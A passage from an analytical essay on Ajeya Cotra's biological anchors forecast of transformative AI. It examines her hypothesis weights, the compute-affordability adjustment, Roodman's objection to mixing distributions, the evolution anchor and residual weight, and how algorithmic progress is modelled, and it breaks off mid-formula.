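| Long-horizon neural network | 15% | 80% | What remains of the 80% for this hypothesis or a cheaper one |
| Evolution anchor | 10% | 90% | What remains of the 90% for this hypothesis or a cheaper one |
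| Larger than any hypothesis predicts | 10% | 100% | Training may be much less efficient than natural selection at finding some necessary ability |

The figures in the table follow Cotra's text. Epoch AI gives the short, medium and long horizons 15%, 30% and 20%, which is five percentage points less for short and five more for long than Cotra gives. Cotra also states that the probabilities of the three hypotheses requiring the least compute add up to 35%, as they do with her figures; with Epoch AI's, they add up to 30%. The totals of 80% and 90% are the same with both sets of figures.

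One drawback of setting weights by subtraction is that raising the medium-horizon weight to 40% would have cut the long-horizon weight to 5%, even if Cotra had learned nothing new about long horizons. She argues at length that the amount of compute in the long-horizon hypothesis, or less, is likely to be enough, but she gives much less argument for a 15% chance that that much will be needed.

### Compute that companies could already afford

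The lifetime anchor's 5% includes an adjustment Cotra made before she set the weights. The adjustment quantifies her economic objection to that anchor, which is that some company would probably have trained a transformative model by 2020 if the compute were so cheap.

Cotra applied this argument to each hypothesis separately. Her rule amounts to multiplying the probability of each level of compute, x, by a factor k:

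- k = 0 if x is below 1e23 FLOP, the compute of AlphaStar's training run.
- k = (log10(x) − 23) / 4 if x is between 1e23 and 1e27 FLOP.
- k = 1 if x is above 1e27 FLOP.

She then rescaled each distribution so that its total was 1 again. At the price of AlphaStar's run, 1e25 FLOP would have cost about $100 million, and this level of compute keeps half its original probability. A run of 1e26 FLOP would have cost about $1 billion, and keeps three quarters. (In the interview with Filan, Cotra describes the range as running from $1 million to $30 billion. At AlphaStar's price, $30 billion would buy about 3e27 FLOP, slightly more than the upper limit in her text.)

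In Bayesian terms, k is the probability that nobody would have trained a transformative model by 2020 if x FLOP were enough. A k of one half at 1e25 FLOP means that, if a $100 million training run could have transformed the world economy, there was an even chance that nobody would have carried one out by 2020.

The lifetime anchor lost about 30% of its probability in the adjustment, the short-horizon hypothesis lost about 10%, and each of the others lost less than 5%. A hypothesis that assigned a lot of probability to training runs that use little compute should also become less credible as a whole, and Cotra says she took this into account when she chose the weights.

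Her figures for how much to discount the lifetime anchor are slightly inconsistent. When she explains its 5% weight, she describes the update against it as "almost a factor of ~2". Removing 30% of its probability reduces it by a factor of only about 1.4, and a factor of two would require removing half. If the final weight is 5%, she would have given the anchor about 7% without the adjustment using the smaller factor, or nearly 10% using the larger one.

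Either way, most of the lifetime anchor's low weight comes from her other doubts. If all six hypotheses had started with equal weights of 15%, removing 30% of the lifetime anchor's weight would have lowered it to about 11%. The rest of the drop, to 5%, must come from her view of how machine learning works.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* calls the adjustment small. The final weights imply that it removed a little over 4% of the total probability, about half from the lifetime anchor and half from the short-horizon hypothesis. However, all of it came from below 1e27 FLOP, the range of compute that developers would be able to afford soonest. The forecast gives only a 10% chance of affordable TAI by 2031, so another few percentage points at the low end would have noticeably changed the near-term forecast.

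### Testing the argument from efficient markets

Some people who expected TAI within about five years objected that Cotra trusted markets too much and was ruling out their view in advance. She told Filan that she was sort of ruling it out, though not absolutely. She found it hard to believe that TAI could be trained for $1 million and nobody had done it, but she could accept that it might cost tens of billions. She didn't consider this an extreme assumption about markets, since a perfectly efficient market would presumably have provided $30 billion for such a valuable technology. Filan remarked that the investment might not be worthwhile for someone who thought it carried a high risk of human extinction, but Cotra doubted that the companies involved would be so altruistic.

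The argument is weaker than it looks because the definition of R allows for two to five years of development and assumes suitable data and training environments. Suppose 1e24 FLOP would have been enough, but only after four years of work on the training environment. A company that started in 2017 would not have finished by 2020, even if it had known exactly what to build and had unlimited money.

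For the same reason, Cotra goes too far in setting k to zero below 1e23 FLOP. AlphaStar was one run of this size, on one game, and it didn't produce TAI. Nobody had used that much compute on most of the other tasks she considers possible routes to a transformative model. It is reasonable to think R is probably higher, but that justifies a small k rather than zero.

At the upper end of the range, the argument depends almost entirely on whether companies could have predicted the result, since nobody had tested what a $100 million or $1 billion run would do.

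Cotra makes a broader version of the argument that avoids some of these problems. If TAI were only a few years and a few hundred million dollars away, she would expect existing AI to be adding much more economic value, and investors to be valuing AI companies and the resources they use much more highly. This argument applies even if nobody has finished the training run, but it assumes that investors were good at judging a technology that had never existed, when specialists' forecasts of its arrival differed by many decades. A partial discount between 1e23 and 1e27 FLOP seems fair given the quality of this evidence, but the exact slope is a guess.

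### How the distributions combine

With the weights in place, Cotra combines the hypotheses by taking a weighted average of their probability distributions. If f₁ to f₆ are the six distributions and w₁ to w₆ are their weights, the probability density at each level of compute x is:

p(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + w₆f₆(x)

The result is a mixture distribution. Drawing a value of R from it means first picking a hypothesis at random according to the weights, then picking a level of compute from that hypothesis's distribution.

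The six weights add up to 90%, and the biological anchors cannot be used to estimate how large R would be in the remaining 10% of cases. Cotra represents those cases on her graph with an arbitrary seventh distribution. Its position does not affect the dates, and she includes it only because the plotting software would otherwise stretch the other six to fill 100%.

To get the probability that TAI is affordable in a given year, the model multiplies the share of each hypothesis's distribution that developers could afford by that hypothesis's weight, then adds the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers can afford 90% of the lifetime distribution, 80% of the short-horizon, 55% of the genome, 40% of the medium-horizon, 10% of the long-horizon and 2% of the evolution distribution. The contributions are then 4.5, 16, 5.5, 12, 1.5 and 0.2 percentage points, or about 40% in total.

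The cumulative weights in the table do not give the probability that R is below a given amount of compute. The long-horizon hypothesis and those with lower compute estimates have 80% of the weight combined, but half of the long-horizon distribution lies above 1e38 FLOP, and part of the evolution distribution lies below it.

The cumulative weights roughly indicate the median of R. The three hypotheses that require the least compute have 35% of the weight, and half of the medium-horizon weight adds another 15%, for a total of 50%. If the overlaps between hypotheses roughly cancel out, the median of the mixture is close to the medium-horizon median of 3e34 FLOP.

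This helps to explain why some of Cotra's checks made so little difference. She told Filan that she had tried weighting all the hypotheses equally, and weighting only the three neural network hypotheses equally. The results looked similar to her final forecast. If the residual stays at 10%, weighting all six hypotheses equally gives each 15% and puts the median about a third of the way through the medium-horizon distribution. Using only the neural network hypotheses gives each 30% and puts the median about two thirds of the way through. The median hardly moves because the medium-horizon hypothesis is near the middle in every case.

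The near-term probabilities depend much more on the weights than the median does. Equal weights raise the lifetime anchor's share from 5% to 15%. When Filan asked whether equal weights also gave similar results for early dates, Cotra said that the chance of TAI within 30 years was about the same, but the chances for the next five and ten years were quite different. She was most confident in the median, whereas Open Philanthropy cared more about the early dates.

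### Roodman's objection

David Roodman, an economist who reviewed the draft in April 2020, objected to the mixture itself. He called Cotra's approach "ecumenical" because it gives some weight to several frameworks that contradict one another. He thought the approach was pragmatic and humble but threw away useful information. In principle, all the frameworks estimate the same number, so their estimates should agree.

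In Bayesian reasoning, the usual way to combine independent measurements of the same quantity is to multiply their probability distributions and rescale the result. If the distributions are normal, the combined mean is an average of the original means, with more weight on the more precise measurements. A mixture adds the distributions instead of multiplying them.

The two methods can give very different answers. For example, two estimates of R might follow normal distributions on a logarithmic scale, one centred at 1e31 FLOP and the other at 1e41, each with a standard deviation of two OOMs. An equal mixture has a peak at each centre and very little probability midway between them. Multiplying the distributions gives a single peak at 1e36, with a standard deviation of only about 1.4 OOMs. This puts 68% of the probability between about 4e34 and 3e37 FLOP, a range to which each original estimate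 gives less than 4%.

Roodman acknowledged that this result looks weird. The intuition is that if both measurements are valid, the true value must be somewhere that neither rules out, and the middle is the least unlikely place. This makes sense for two slightly inaccurate thermometers in the same room. If one reads 19 degrees and the other 21, the temperature is probably about 20.

Cotra's hypotheses are more like rival explanations than separate measurements of the same quantity. The short-horizon hypothesis is that feedback every few seconds or minutes is enough, and the long-horizon hypothesis is that it isn't. At most one of them can describe the way to train a transformative model with the least compute. The standard Bayesian method for combining rival explanations is a mixture of their distributions, often called model averaging. Multiplying the distributions would produce confidence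 in a value that none of the explanations predicts.

Multiplication would also be a mistake because the estimates aren't independent. Cotra told Filan that every anchor depends, directly or indirectly, on the computing power of the brain. If the estimate of that power is wrong, several of the hypotheses are wrong in the same direction, and multiplying them would treat their shared error as independent agreement.

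Both methods would be wrong if the hypotheses were separate routes to TAI, several of which might work. R is the least compute that would be enough, so it would then equal the compute needed for the least demanding route. Suppose two independent routes each have a 30% chance of being affordable by some date. An equal mixture gives a 30% chance that TAI is affordable, but the chance that at least one route is affordable is 51%. Cotra avoids this problem by defining her weights in terms of the least compute that would be enough. The 15% on the long-horizon hypothesis is her probability that long horizons are necessary, not her probability that a long-horizon run would work.

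Roodman used the mathematics to argue that Cotra should look for the least implausible way to reconcile the frameworks, and perhaps settle on a single framework that draws on several of them. He didn't really want her to multiply her distributions mechanically. He suggested modelling two levels of training. The inner level trains the parameters of a single network, much as an animal learns while it grows up. The outer level adjusts the design of the network and its training, as AI researchers do and evolution did. Each outer step requires a whole training run at the inner level.

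A simplified version shows how this could connect the anchors. If each inner run tests one design and takes 1e24 FLOP, the computation of a human childhood, then a search of 100 runs takes 1e26 FLOP, and a search of 1e17 runs takes 1e41 FLOP, as much as the evolution anchor. Choosing between the lifetime and evolution anchors then means estimating how many designs researchers have to try. This is a clearer question, although nobody knew the answer in 2020.

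The objection is weaker against the three neural network hypotheses, which together have 65% of the weight. They share one framework and differ only in the effective horizon length, H, so their weights amount to a probability distribution over H. If one of the three is right, Cotra's weights imply a 31% chance that H is short, a 46% chance that it is medium and a 23% chance that it is long, and the median H is about five hours.

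Evidence about H would therefore move probability between them, and Cotra told Filan that such evidence would change her mind the most. She suggested training a model on a puzzle game such as *Baba Is You*, with levels that take a good human player about an hour and give no score until the player solves them. The effective horizon should then be between 30 minutes and an hour. If the training took much less compute than such a horizon implies, she would put a lot more weight on the short-horizon hypothesis.

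## What the evolution anchor and the unassigned 10% stand for

Cotra gives the evolution anchor a weight of 10% and leaves another 10%, the residual weight, for requirements larger than any hypothesis predicts. Together they cover cases where 2020 methods would need more computation than the long-horizon hypothesis suggests, including any where those methods would never work. Both weights matter a great deal for judging whether 2020 methods would suffice, but they rest on relatively little research. Cotra spent less time on the evolution anchor than on any other hypothesis.

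### Counting evolution's computation

Cotra multiplies the time since the first neurons by the computation that nervous systems performed each second. Virtually all animals have neurons, so she dates the first ones to when animals split from other organisms with complex cells. TimeTree, an online database of when groups of species diverged, dates this split to about 600 million years ago. She rounds this to 1e16 seconds, though it is closer to 2e16. She told Filan that the period was 1.2 billion years, or almost 4e16 seconds. These figures differ by less than an order of magnitude.

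For the computation per second, she starts with nematodes, a group of tiny worms. Somewhere between 1e20 and 1e22 of them are alive at any time. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, and Cotra assumes that each worm performs about 10,000 FLOP/s. Taking the middle of the population range, all the nematodes together perform 1e25 FLOP/s. Seven billion people at 1e15 FLOP/s each come to 7e24, slightly less. But there have been billions of people only very recently, whereas the number of tiny animals has probably stayed similar throughout. She therefore treats the average ancestor as a nematode in a population of 1e21:

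1e16 seconds × 1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s per animal = 1e41 FLOP

The hypothesis refers to the computation in all animal brains, but this calculation counts only nematodes, as a representative population. Leaving out other animals with small nervous systems probably matters little on this scale, since it would take nine more groups as large as the nematodes to raise the total by one order of magnitude.

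Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, write that the calculation assumes that neuron activity captures what it took to produce human intelligence and that FLOP are a reasonable measure of that activity. They call the result a soft upper bound on the computation researchers should need, though several critics they review think it leaves out a lot of computation, such as that needed to simulate the environment.

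### Why the distribution leans towards lower values

Cotra turns 1e41 FLOP into a probability distribution in two steps. She first allows for uncertainty about the length of the period, the population size, the computation in a nematode's nervous system, and how machine learning architectures compare with brains. She then multiplies the result by an adjustment factor with a median of about one, a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, and a left skew.

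On a logarithmic compute scale, a left skew means that the long tail is on the low side, so the probability falls off more slowly below 1e41 FLOP than above it. The lifetime anchor has the opposite skew. The evolution anchor is skewed left because if a search as wasteful as natural selection would succeed, many searches that are more efficient might succeed too, and nobody knows how much compute they could save.

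Cotra's model allows the 2020 compute requirement, R, to exceed evolution's computation. The evolution anchor has a median of 1e41 FLOP, so half of its 10% weight, or five percentage points, lies above that figure. With the unassigned 10% added, her weights imply at least a 15% chance that R exceeds 1e41 FLOP.

Cotra could easily have set the evolution anchor's median lower, given the ways she sees to improve on natural selection. Lowering it would have been consistent with her treatment of the lifetime anchor, which she had already moved up from its biological starting point. Her reasons for leaving the evolution anchor where it was included simplicity and the possibility that she had underestimated evolution's computation. For example, she might have missed the precursors of neurons, or the computation needed to simulate the DNA of early animals that had hardly any neurons. She called leaving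 the median alone an "easy fudge" to make up for this.

She also wanted the evolution anchor to require more computation than the long-horizon hypothesis, because it is supposed to describe a world in which training is less efficient than SGD normally is. The long-horizon median is 1e38 FLOP, so lowering the evolution anchor by several OOMs could have reversed that order. Finally, she expected some machine learning researchers to argue that TAI would take far more computation than evolution used, and thought the distribution should give weight to their view.

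The last reason is the weakest because the residual weight already covers that view, so giving it a share of the evolution anchor as well partly counts it twice. The other reasons are sensible ways to handle a rough estimate, but they provide little evidence about how efficient researchers would be compared with natural selection.

### What the evolution anchor assumes about methods

Like the long-horizon and genome hypotheses, the evolution anchor assumes that a transformative model needs some ability that natural selection favoured, such as learning from few examples. The long-horizon hypothesis assumes that SGD can find this ability with about as much data per parameter as existing networks would need, whereas the evolution anchor assumes that modern architectures and training algorithms reduce the computation needed very little compared with simulating natural selection from a primitive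 starting point, such as a randomly connected net of a few dozen nerve cells.

This view is pessimistic about deep learning, but it could be true even if deep learning is vastly more efficient than evolution at producing vision or language. It requires only that one necessary ability is as hard for deep learning to produce as it was for evolution.

The hypothesis leaves the size of the model open. A run of 1e41 FLOP could train a network much larger than a brain, or a smaller one on far more data than the scaling law predicts. Cotra adds that the model could start small and grow during training, as brains did over evolutionary history.

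Some of these runs would be recognisable as the deep learning of 2020. Developers could put agents in a simulated world and adjust their neural networks by gradient descent, much as DeepMind and OpenAI did with games. In other runs, a program could mutate a string of instructions for building a brain and keep the mutations that helped, with no gradient descent in the outer search. Researchers in 2020 knew how to write either kind of program, so both can count towards R.

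Cotra told Filan that the biological approach is "kind of timeless", because someone could have made the basic argument about the brain's computing power at any point since about 1950. This is especially true of the evolution anchor. A person who believes that 1e41 FLOP would be enough, because natural selection used about that much, needs to know very little about the strengths of 2020 methods.

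### What the remaining 10% covers

The unassigned 10% is the probability that none of the six hypotheses works in any form, even if developers have all the data and training environments they need. It doesn't cover delays caused by missing data, regulation or lack of money.

Cotra keeps the residual at 10% partly because a run on the scale of the evolution anchor leaves a lot of room for waste. The model could be more than eight orders of magnitude larger than the models of 2020 and still train on much more data than the scaling law predicts.

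She can understand someone giving only a one-third chance to the long-horizon hypothesis or one requiring less compute, but she sees no case for going as low as 50% once the evolution anchor is included. The two medians are just three OOMs apart, but only the higher one has a natural precedent, since natural selection produced intelligence with something like 1e41 FLOP, if her calculation is right. The long-horizon estimate extrapolates a scaling law from networks many OOMs smaller than a brain.

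### Two ways to fall short

Cotra gives two different kinds of reason why R might exceed the long-horizon estimate. One is that the network could represent a transformative model, but training can't find it. SGD improves the model in small steps, so it can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change to the parameters makes the model worse even though far better settings exist elsewhere. There might be astronomically many bad minima for every transformative model.

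In the other case, the method works but the estimate is too small. Underestimating the size of the model would be enough to cause this. By the scaling formula, if a transformative model needs about 46 times Cotra's central estimate of computation per subjective second, the long-horizon median rises from 1e38 to 1e41 FLOP. If it needs about 2,000 times that estimate, the median rises to 1e44 FLOP, which is probably in the range the residual weight covers, even though SGD works as expected.

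Cheaper hardware and larger budgets will eventually help if the estimate is too small, but if SGD can't find the solution, scaling it up will achieve little and somebody will have to invent a better method.

It was hard to tell these possibilities apart in 2020. Cotra thinks models may have failed to learn complex new skills quickly because they were too small, but we would expect the same failure if SGD could never find that ability. Training larger models could help test this. Steady improvement at learning new skills would favour her explanation, while no improvement over several orders of magnitude would suggest a deeper problem.

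The division between the evolution anchor and the residual weight doesn't neatly match the division between estimates that are too small and a method that can't work. In the example of 1e44 FLOP, the method works, but the case belongs to the residual. If SGD got stuck every time but a simulation of natural selection succeeded at 1e41 FLOP, the evolution anchor would be right even though SGD had failed.

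The distinction also blurs once both failures are measured in compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a long-horizon run of 1e38 FLOP has a one-in-a-million chance of avoiding the bad minima. Developers who kept repeating the run would need about a million attempts on average, or 1e44 FLOP. The training method is very unreliable in this case, but R is the same as if the method worked perfectly and the model had to be 2,000 times larger.

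We therefore can't tell from Cotra's weights how much of the 20% is doubt about gradient descent and how much is doubt about her numbers. Two people could agree on every weight and still disagree about whether deep learning has a fundamental limit.

### How the residual affects the dates

The "dummy distribution" on Cotra's graph is only a placeholder, but the size of the residual affects the dates because she calculates them assuming that the residual cases produce no TAI this century. With a residual of 10%, the forecast probability of TAI by 2100 can't exceed 90%, however cheap computation becomes.

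Cotra calls this assumption somewhat conservative, but it is close to what the rest of her model would imply. At the price of AlphaStar's training run, a dollar bought about 1e17 FLOP. She told Filan that she assumed hardware would improve by another six orders of magnitude over the next 80 years, and that spending on a training run would level off at roughly a trillion dollars. That would buy about 1e35 FLOP in 2100. Better algorithms would have to cut a requirement of 1e41 FLOP by a factor of a million to bring it within reach, and most of the residual cases would need a larger cut.

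Cotra gave Filan a different account of how the model treats the residual. She said the probability that none of the hypotheses is enough falls gradually from 10% in 2020 to 3% in 2100, to try to allow for breakthroughs. That would make the ceiling in 2100 97%.

The forecast's result is consistent with the unassigned residual either staying at 10% or tapering to 3%. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a summary of the forecast and the debate around it, puts the chance of TAI by 2100 at almost 80%, below the ceilings of 90% and 97% that those residuals imply. Epoch AI's figure of 78% leaves a 22% chance of no affordable TAI by then. Hypotheses that require more compute than anyone can afford in 2100 account for 12 of those 22 percentage points if the residual stays at 10%, and 19 if it tapers to 3%.

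The choice makes little difference to the median, since a residual falling linearly from 10% to 3% would still be about 7% in 2052. The starting value matters more. The table shows roughly how the forecast would change if the residual were fixed at other values, with the six weights scaled proportionally.

| Residual weight | TAI affordable by 2031 | By 2052 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11% | 56% | 87% |
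| 10% (Cotra's choice) | 10% | 50% | 78% |
| 25% | 8% | 42% | 65% |
| 50% | 6% | 28% | 43% |

If 25% is left unassigned, which Cotra considers defensible, the forecast reaches 50% when her original forecast would have reached 60%. Her 2022 update puts that date at about 2064, so the median becomes about twelve years later. The probability by 2031 falls by less than two percentage points. Such doubts make little difference to the near-term probabilities that Open Philanthropy cared about most, unless they are much stronger than Cotra thinks anyone could justify.

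### Reading the 90% and the 80%

Either 90% or 80% could be read as Cotra's probability that existing AI methods would suffice. She gave 90% to the evolution anchor or a hypothesis requiring less compute, and 80% to the long-horizon hypothesis or one requiring less compute.

In 2022, she described the 80% as the chance that scaling up 2020 techniques would produce a transformative model, given a large but not astronomical amount of computation and enough data to match. The 80% is the better measure of confidence in deep learning because the 90% also includes cases where human-designed methods barely improve on natural selection.

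"Not astronomically large" is still a generous standard. At AlphaStar's price, 1e38 FLOP would have cost a billion trillion dollars, and it is a thousand times more than the 1e35 FLOP that hardware and spending might provide in 2100. The median of Cotra's mixture is close to 3e34 FLOP, so her weights imply only slightly better than even odds that R is below 1e35. This is roughly the probability that 2020 methods would become affordable this century without further algorithmic progress. It is much lower than 80%, and it is more relevant to whether hardware and money alone would be enough.

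None of these figures is the probability that TAI needs no new ideas. R allows for a few years of development, so even the 80% covers cases that need some innovation. The forecast's dates also depend on decades of later algorithmic progress, and it isn't obvious which discoveries would count as progress within the paradigm and which as breakthroughs.

The weights also concern which methods would be enough, and these may differ from the methods developers eventually use. Suppose 2020 methods would work at 1e36 FLOP, but in 2040 someone finds an approach that needs only 1e30. The first transformative model would then depend on a new idea, even though the old methods would have worked with more compute. Karnofsky makes a related point in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, where he argues that most of AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's criticism concerns assumptions about how TAI will be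 developed that the forecast explicitly does not make.

The unassigned 10% is also not the probability that a new idea is necessary. If R is 1e44 FLOP because the model has to be very large, 2020 methods would work in principle, and a new idea would be needed only because nobody could pay for the training run.

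## Where algorithmic progress ends and a new paradigm begins

Cotra's weights describe how much compute a transformative model would have needed in 2020. To forecast later years, she also estimates how much algorithmic progress will lower that figure. Her cutoff at 1e23 FLOP applies only to 2020, and she allows that the requirement may later fall below it.

For each hypothesis, she chooses a halving time (how long researchers take to halve the compute needed) and a cap on the total gain by 2100. The compute requirement falls at a steady rate at first, then levels off as the gain approaches the cap. The last column of the table shows how long it would take to reach each cap if the initial rate never slowed.

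| Hypothesis | Halving time | Cap on total gain | Median in 2020 (FLOP) | Median by 2100 (FLOP) | Years to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 3.5 years | 100x | 1e28 | 1e26 | 23 |
| Short-horizon neural network | 3 years | 100x | 1e31 | 3e29 | 20 |
| Genome anchor | 3 years | 1,000x | 3e33 | 3e30 | 30 |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 2 years | 1,000x | 3e34 | 3e31 | 20 |
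| Long-horizon neural network | 2 years | 10,000x | 1e38 | 1e34 | 27 |
| Evolution anchor | 2 years | 100,000x | 1e41 | 1e36 | 33 |

(The short-horizon medians are only about 33 times apart, although the cap is 100. This makes sense if the unrounded 2020 median is about 3e31, as the other neural network medians suggest.)

Cotra assumes that harder problems leave more room for improvement, so the hypotheses' medians move closer together over time. The lifetime and evolution medians are 13 orders of magnitude apart in 2020 and 10 apart in 2100. In her forecast, most of the century's algorithmic progress happens in the first few decades.

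### Where the halving times come from

Cotra took her rates mainly from Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They retrained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019, stopping each when it matched the accuracy that the AlexNet network reached in 2012. The 2019 classifier needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Across the six, the compute needed halved about every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown also found that the running time of commercial software on a standard set of optimisation problems had halved about every 13 months for 21 years, with the hardware held fixed.

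She also relied on Paul Christiano's reading of a 2013 study by Katja Grace, which covered progress in six areas of computing. Christiano thought the study was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra then chose slower rates than most of this evidence suggested, and she explains why in a passage reproduced in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Image classification is a narrow problem with a clear benchmark that many researchers could work on directly. They couldn't work directly on a transformative model because nobody had trained one, so any savings in computation would have to carry over from other tasks. A transformative model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement before the total computation needed to train it halved.

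These are fair reasons to doubt that the trend would carry over, but they don't establish that progress would be slower. Matching AlexNet was an easy target by 2019, and researchers may have had little left to gain on it. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites later research that measured progress an order of magnitude faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Cotra wrote that she had done very little research on the subject and that some readers would reasonably want to adjust the rates in the other direction.

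Cotra's use of a single number for each rate hides a great deal of uncertainty. Over 15 years, an algorithmic gain of 1.4x a year compounds to about 160x, while a gain of 3x a year compounds to about 14 million x. Allowing for both rates would make both early and late dates more likely. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* predicts that computing prices will fall more slowly than in her forecast. It suggests similar caution about anything that depends on cheap hardware, which may include algorithmic progress, and so raises the possibility that algorithms will also improve more slowly than she assumes.

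### Breakthroughs

Cotra describes two kinds of progress. One is steady improvement, which her halving times cover. The other is a breakthrough that takes the difficulty of training a transformative model from "astronomically large" or "impossible" to "broadly feasible". In the version she described to Filan, breakthroughs affect only the residual weight, which falls from 10% in 2020 to 3% in 2100. That drop allows a seven-percentage-point chance of such a breakthrough over 80 years.

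The model leaves out a large class of discoveries. Suppose that the requirement, R, is 1e38 FLOP and that in 2035 someone finds a method that needs only 1e30. A requirement of 1e38 belongs to the long-horizon hypothesis, so the residual doesn't cover it. The model caps reductions under that hypothesis at 10,000x, so the requirement can fall only to 1e34. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees that a breakthrough could bring TAI sooner for reasons the framework essentially doesn't model.

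Yudkowsky made a sharper objection in an imagined dialogue with Open Philanthropy. He argued that if algorithms had become only about fifty times more efficient since the years before deep learning, the older techniques should be able to reproduce any result of 2021 with fifty times as much computing power. He expects the reader to find this absurd. Astral Codex Ten takes his point to be that the forecast allows for normal scientific progress but not for paradigm shifts, and counts it among his most persuasive arguments.

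The objection is right that the measurement is limited, because Hernandez and Brown compared deep networks with one another on a task that the oldest of them could already do. We can't infer from their 44x figure how much compute a method from before deep learning would need to write an essay, or whether any amount would be enough. But Cotra uses the rate to project forward from 2020, so a paradigm shift not reflected in the rate would make her dates too late rather than too early.

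Hardware forecasts have the same difficulty. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an analysis of the role of computing power in Cotra's model, points out that Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, is useful within one era of computing. It doesn't capture a change of chip architecture, such as the switch from ordinary processors to graphics processors that helped start the deep learning boom. Forecasters can still measure such a change afterwards by how many FLOP a dollar buys, but algorithms have no equally natural unit.

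### One discovery, three possible entries

The inequality R / A ≤ P × S separates the 2020 requirement, R, from later algorithmic gains, A, but a forecaster who learns of a new method has to decide which term to record it in. Suppose that training a transformative model in 2020 would have taken 3e34 FLOP because the model needed feedback over hours. A few years later, somebody gets the same result from feedback every few seconds, and the compute needed falls a thousandfold to 3e31 FLOP.

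A forecaster could record the discovery as a gain in A. A thousandfold gain equals 20 years of progress at Cotra's medium-horizon rate and uses up the whole cap. Alternatively, the forecaster could move weight from the medium-horizon to the short-horizon hypothesis, whose median is about a thousand times lower. Either change alone gives roughly the right compute estimate. Making both changes gives 3e28 FLOP, which is a thousand times too low, while making neither leaves the estimate at 3e34, a thousand times too high.

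The forecaster might also decide that the method is a new paradigm, and that 2020 methods were therefore insufficient. In Cotra's model, the forecaster would then raise the residual weight. But TAI arrives this century in few or none of the residual cases, so the forecast would move later even though the discovery made TAI a thousand times cheaper.

R is a fixed fact about 2020, so later inventions can't change it, though new evidence can change someone's estimate of it. The weights should change only when researchers learn more about what 2020 methods could do, and savings from later inventions belong in A. A new method can provide both kinds of evidence, which makes it easy to count the same success twice. For example, someone who sees a reasoning model do well in 2025 may shift weight towards short horizons and also count the model's performance as faster algorithmic progress.

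Cotra's definitions also contain a smaller overlap. R already includes two to five years of development, but she counts algorithmic gains in A from 2020 onwards. If that development includes general improvements in efficiency, she counts those years' gains twice, in both R and A. The overlap hardly matters at her medium-horizon rate, where five years of progress comes to less than a factor of six, but five years at 3x a year would come to more than 200x.

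Algorithms and hardware overlap in another way. *Transformative AI and Compute* reports Cotra's estimate that computing could become about 144 times cheaper in roughly 20 years. A factor of six comes from chips designed for deep learning, with features such as low-precision arithmetic. Training at low precision also requires algorithms that tolerate rounding errors. Counting the full saving as both hardware and algorithmic progress would add an extra factor of up to six to the forecast.

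### Applying the few-years test

Cotra counts a method as a 2020 method if it existed in 2020 or if researchers could have developed it in a few years. This covers more than tuning existing systems, and even a replacement for SGD could count if researchers could have developed it soon enough.

Compute-optimal scaling clearly counts as algorithmic progress rather than a new paradigm. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that developers had been making language models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. A smaller model trained on more text performed better with the same compute. The finding changed neither the architecture nor the training algorithm, and it came within two years of the forecast.

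The finding's effect on the estimate of R is less clear. The researchers' rule of thumb was about 20 words or word fragments per parameter, whereas the hand calculation for Cotra's brain-sized model uses about two examples per parameter. Cotra sets the model's size by comparison with the brain, so using the newer ratio makes her estimate about ten times larger. But the finding also reduced the compute needed to reach any given level of performance. A forecaster who raises A because of the finding but keeps the old data formula has accounted for only one of these two effects.

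The basic mixture-of-experts design counts as a 2020 method without any allowance for development time, since Cotra cites a mixture-of-experts model from that year, GShard. Later refinements count as algorithmic progress if they took longer to develop than the few years that R allows.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback also passes. Cotra's customer service example uses it to train a model on people's ratings, and she links to a method that researchers had published in 2017. The technique is one of the shortcuts that could make the effective horizon short. Its later success in chatbots was evidence about R and a reason to move some weight towards the short-horizon hypothesis. It was weaker evidence that algorithms had improved since 2020.

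Reinforcement learning on long reasoning is a closer case. Developers have a model write out many steps before it answers, then reward it for correct answers. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* dates this change to around 2024 and associates it with a jump in the length of tasks that models could complete. That date falls within a five-year allowance but not a two-year one.

The ingredients were available in 2020. Cotra suggests improving a code-writing model by rewarding it when its programs run without errors and pass their tests. The later method applies the same idea to longer chains of reasoning, using networks of a familiar kind. A team with unlimited compute in 2020 could have trained a much larger language model and tried the method on it. I count it as a 2020 method, though someone who limits the allowance to engineering and tuning could reasonably disagree.

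The method also shifts some of the compute from training to use. A model that writes thousands of words of reasoning uses much more compute per task than one that answers immediately. R counts only training compute, so longer reasoning could lower R while increasing the compute needed to run the finished model. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* notes that the change affected something Cotra wasn't measuring, and doesn't consider it the kind of paradigm shift Yudkowsky seemed to predict.

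A hypothetical model that remembers months of work and picks up new skills on the job as quickly as a person does could pass or fail the test, depending on how developers achieved this. If they ran ordinary gradient descent on each day's records, the method would be well within reach of 2020 techniques. If they needed a new learning rule that researchers found only in 2032, it would fail, because the test allows only a few years. Even then, the discovery would show only that the ability could be achieved with less compute, since 2020 methods might have produced it at a scale that nobody had tried.

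The test also doesn't specify whether the few years of work after 2020 are by the whole field or by one laboratory, which would do far less. The imagined team also has as much compute as it wants, which would let it run experiments that real researchers lacked the compute to run. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* endorses the argument that compute is a prerequisite for algorithmic innovation because researchers need it for experiments. If so, a team with unlimited compute might have found in three years what took the field ten, and R would include more of the later discoveries than their dates suggest.

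### What a gain in effective compute means

Effective compute measures all these improvements on one scale. According to the Epoch AI figures in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, physical training compute grew by 3.6x a year and algorithms improved by 3.0x a year, so effective compute grew by about 10.7x a year, allowing for rounding.

To find the algorithmic factor, researchers ask how much compute an old method would need to match a new one. Suppose that the old method's error falls with compute, C, as a × C^(−b), and the new method's error falls as a′ × C^(−b′). The new method's gain at compute C is then

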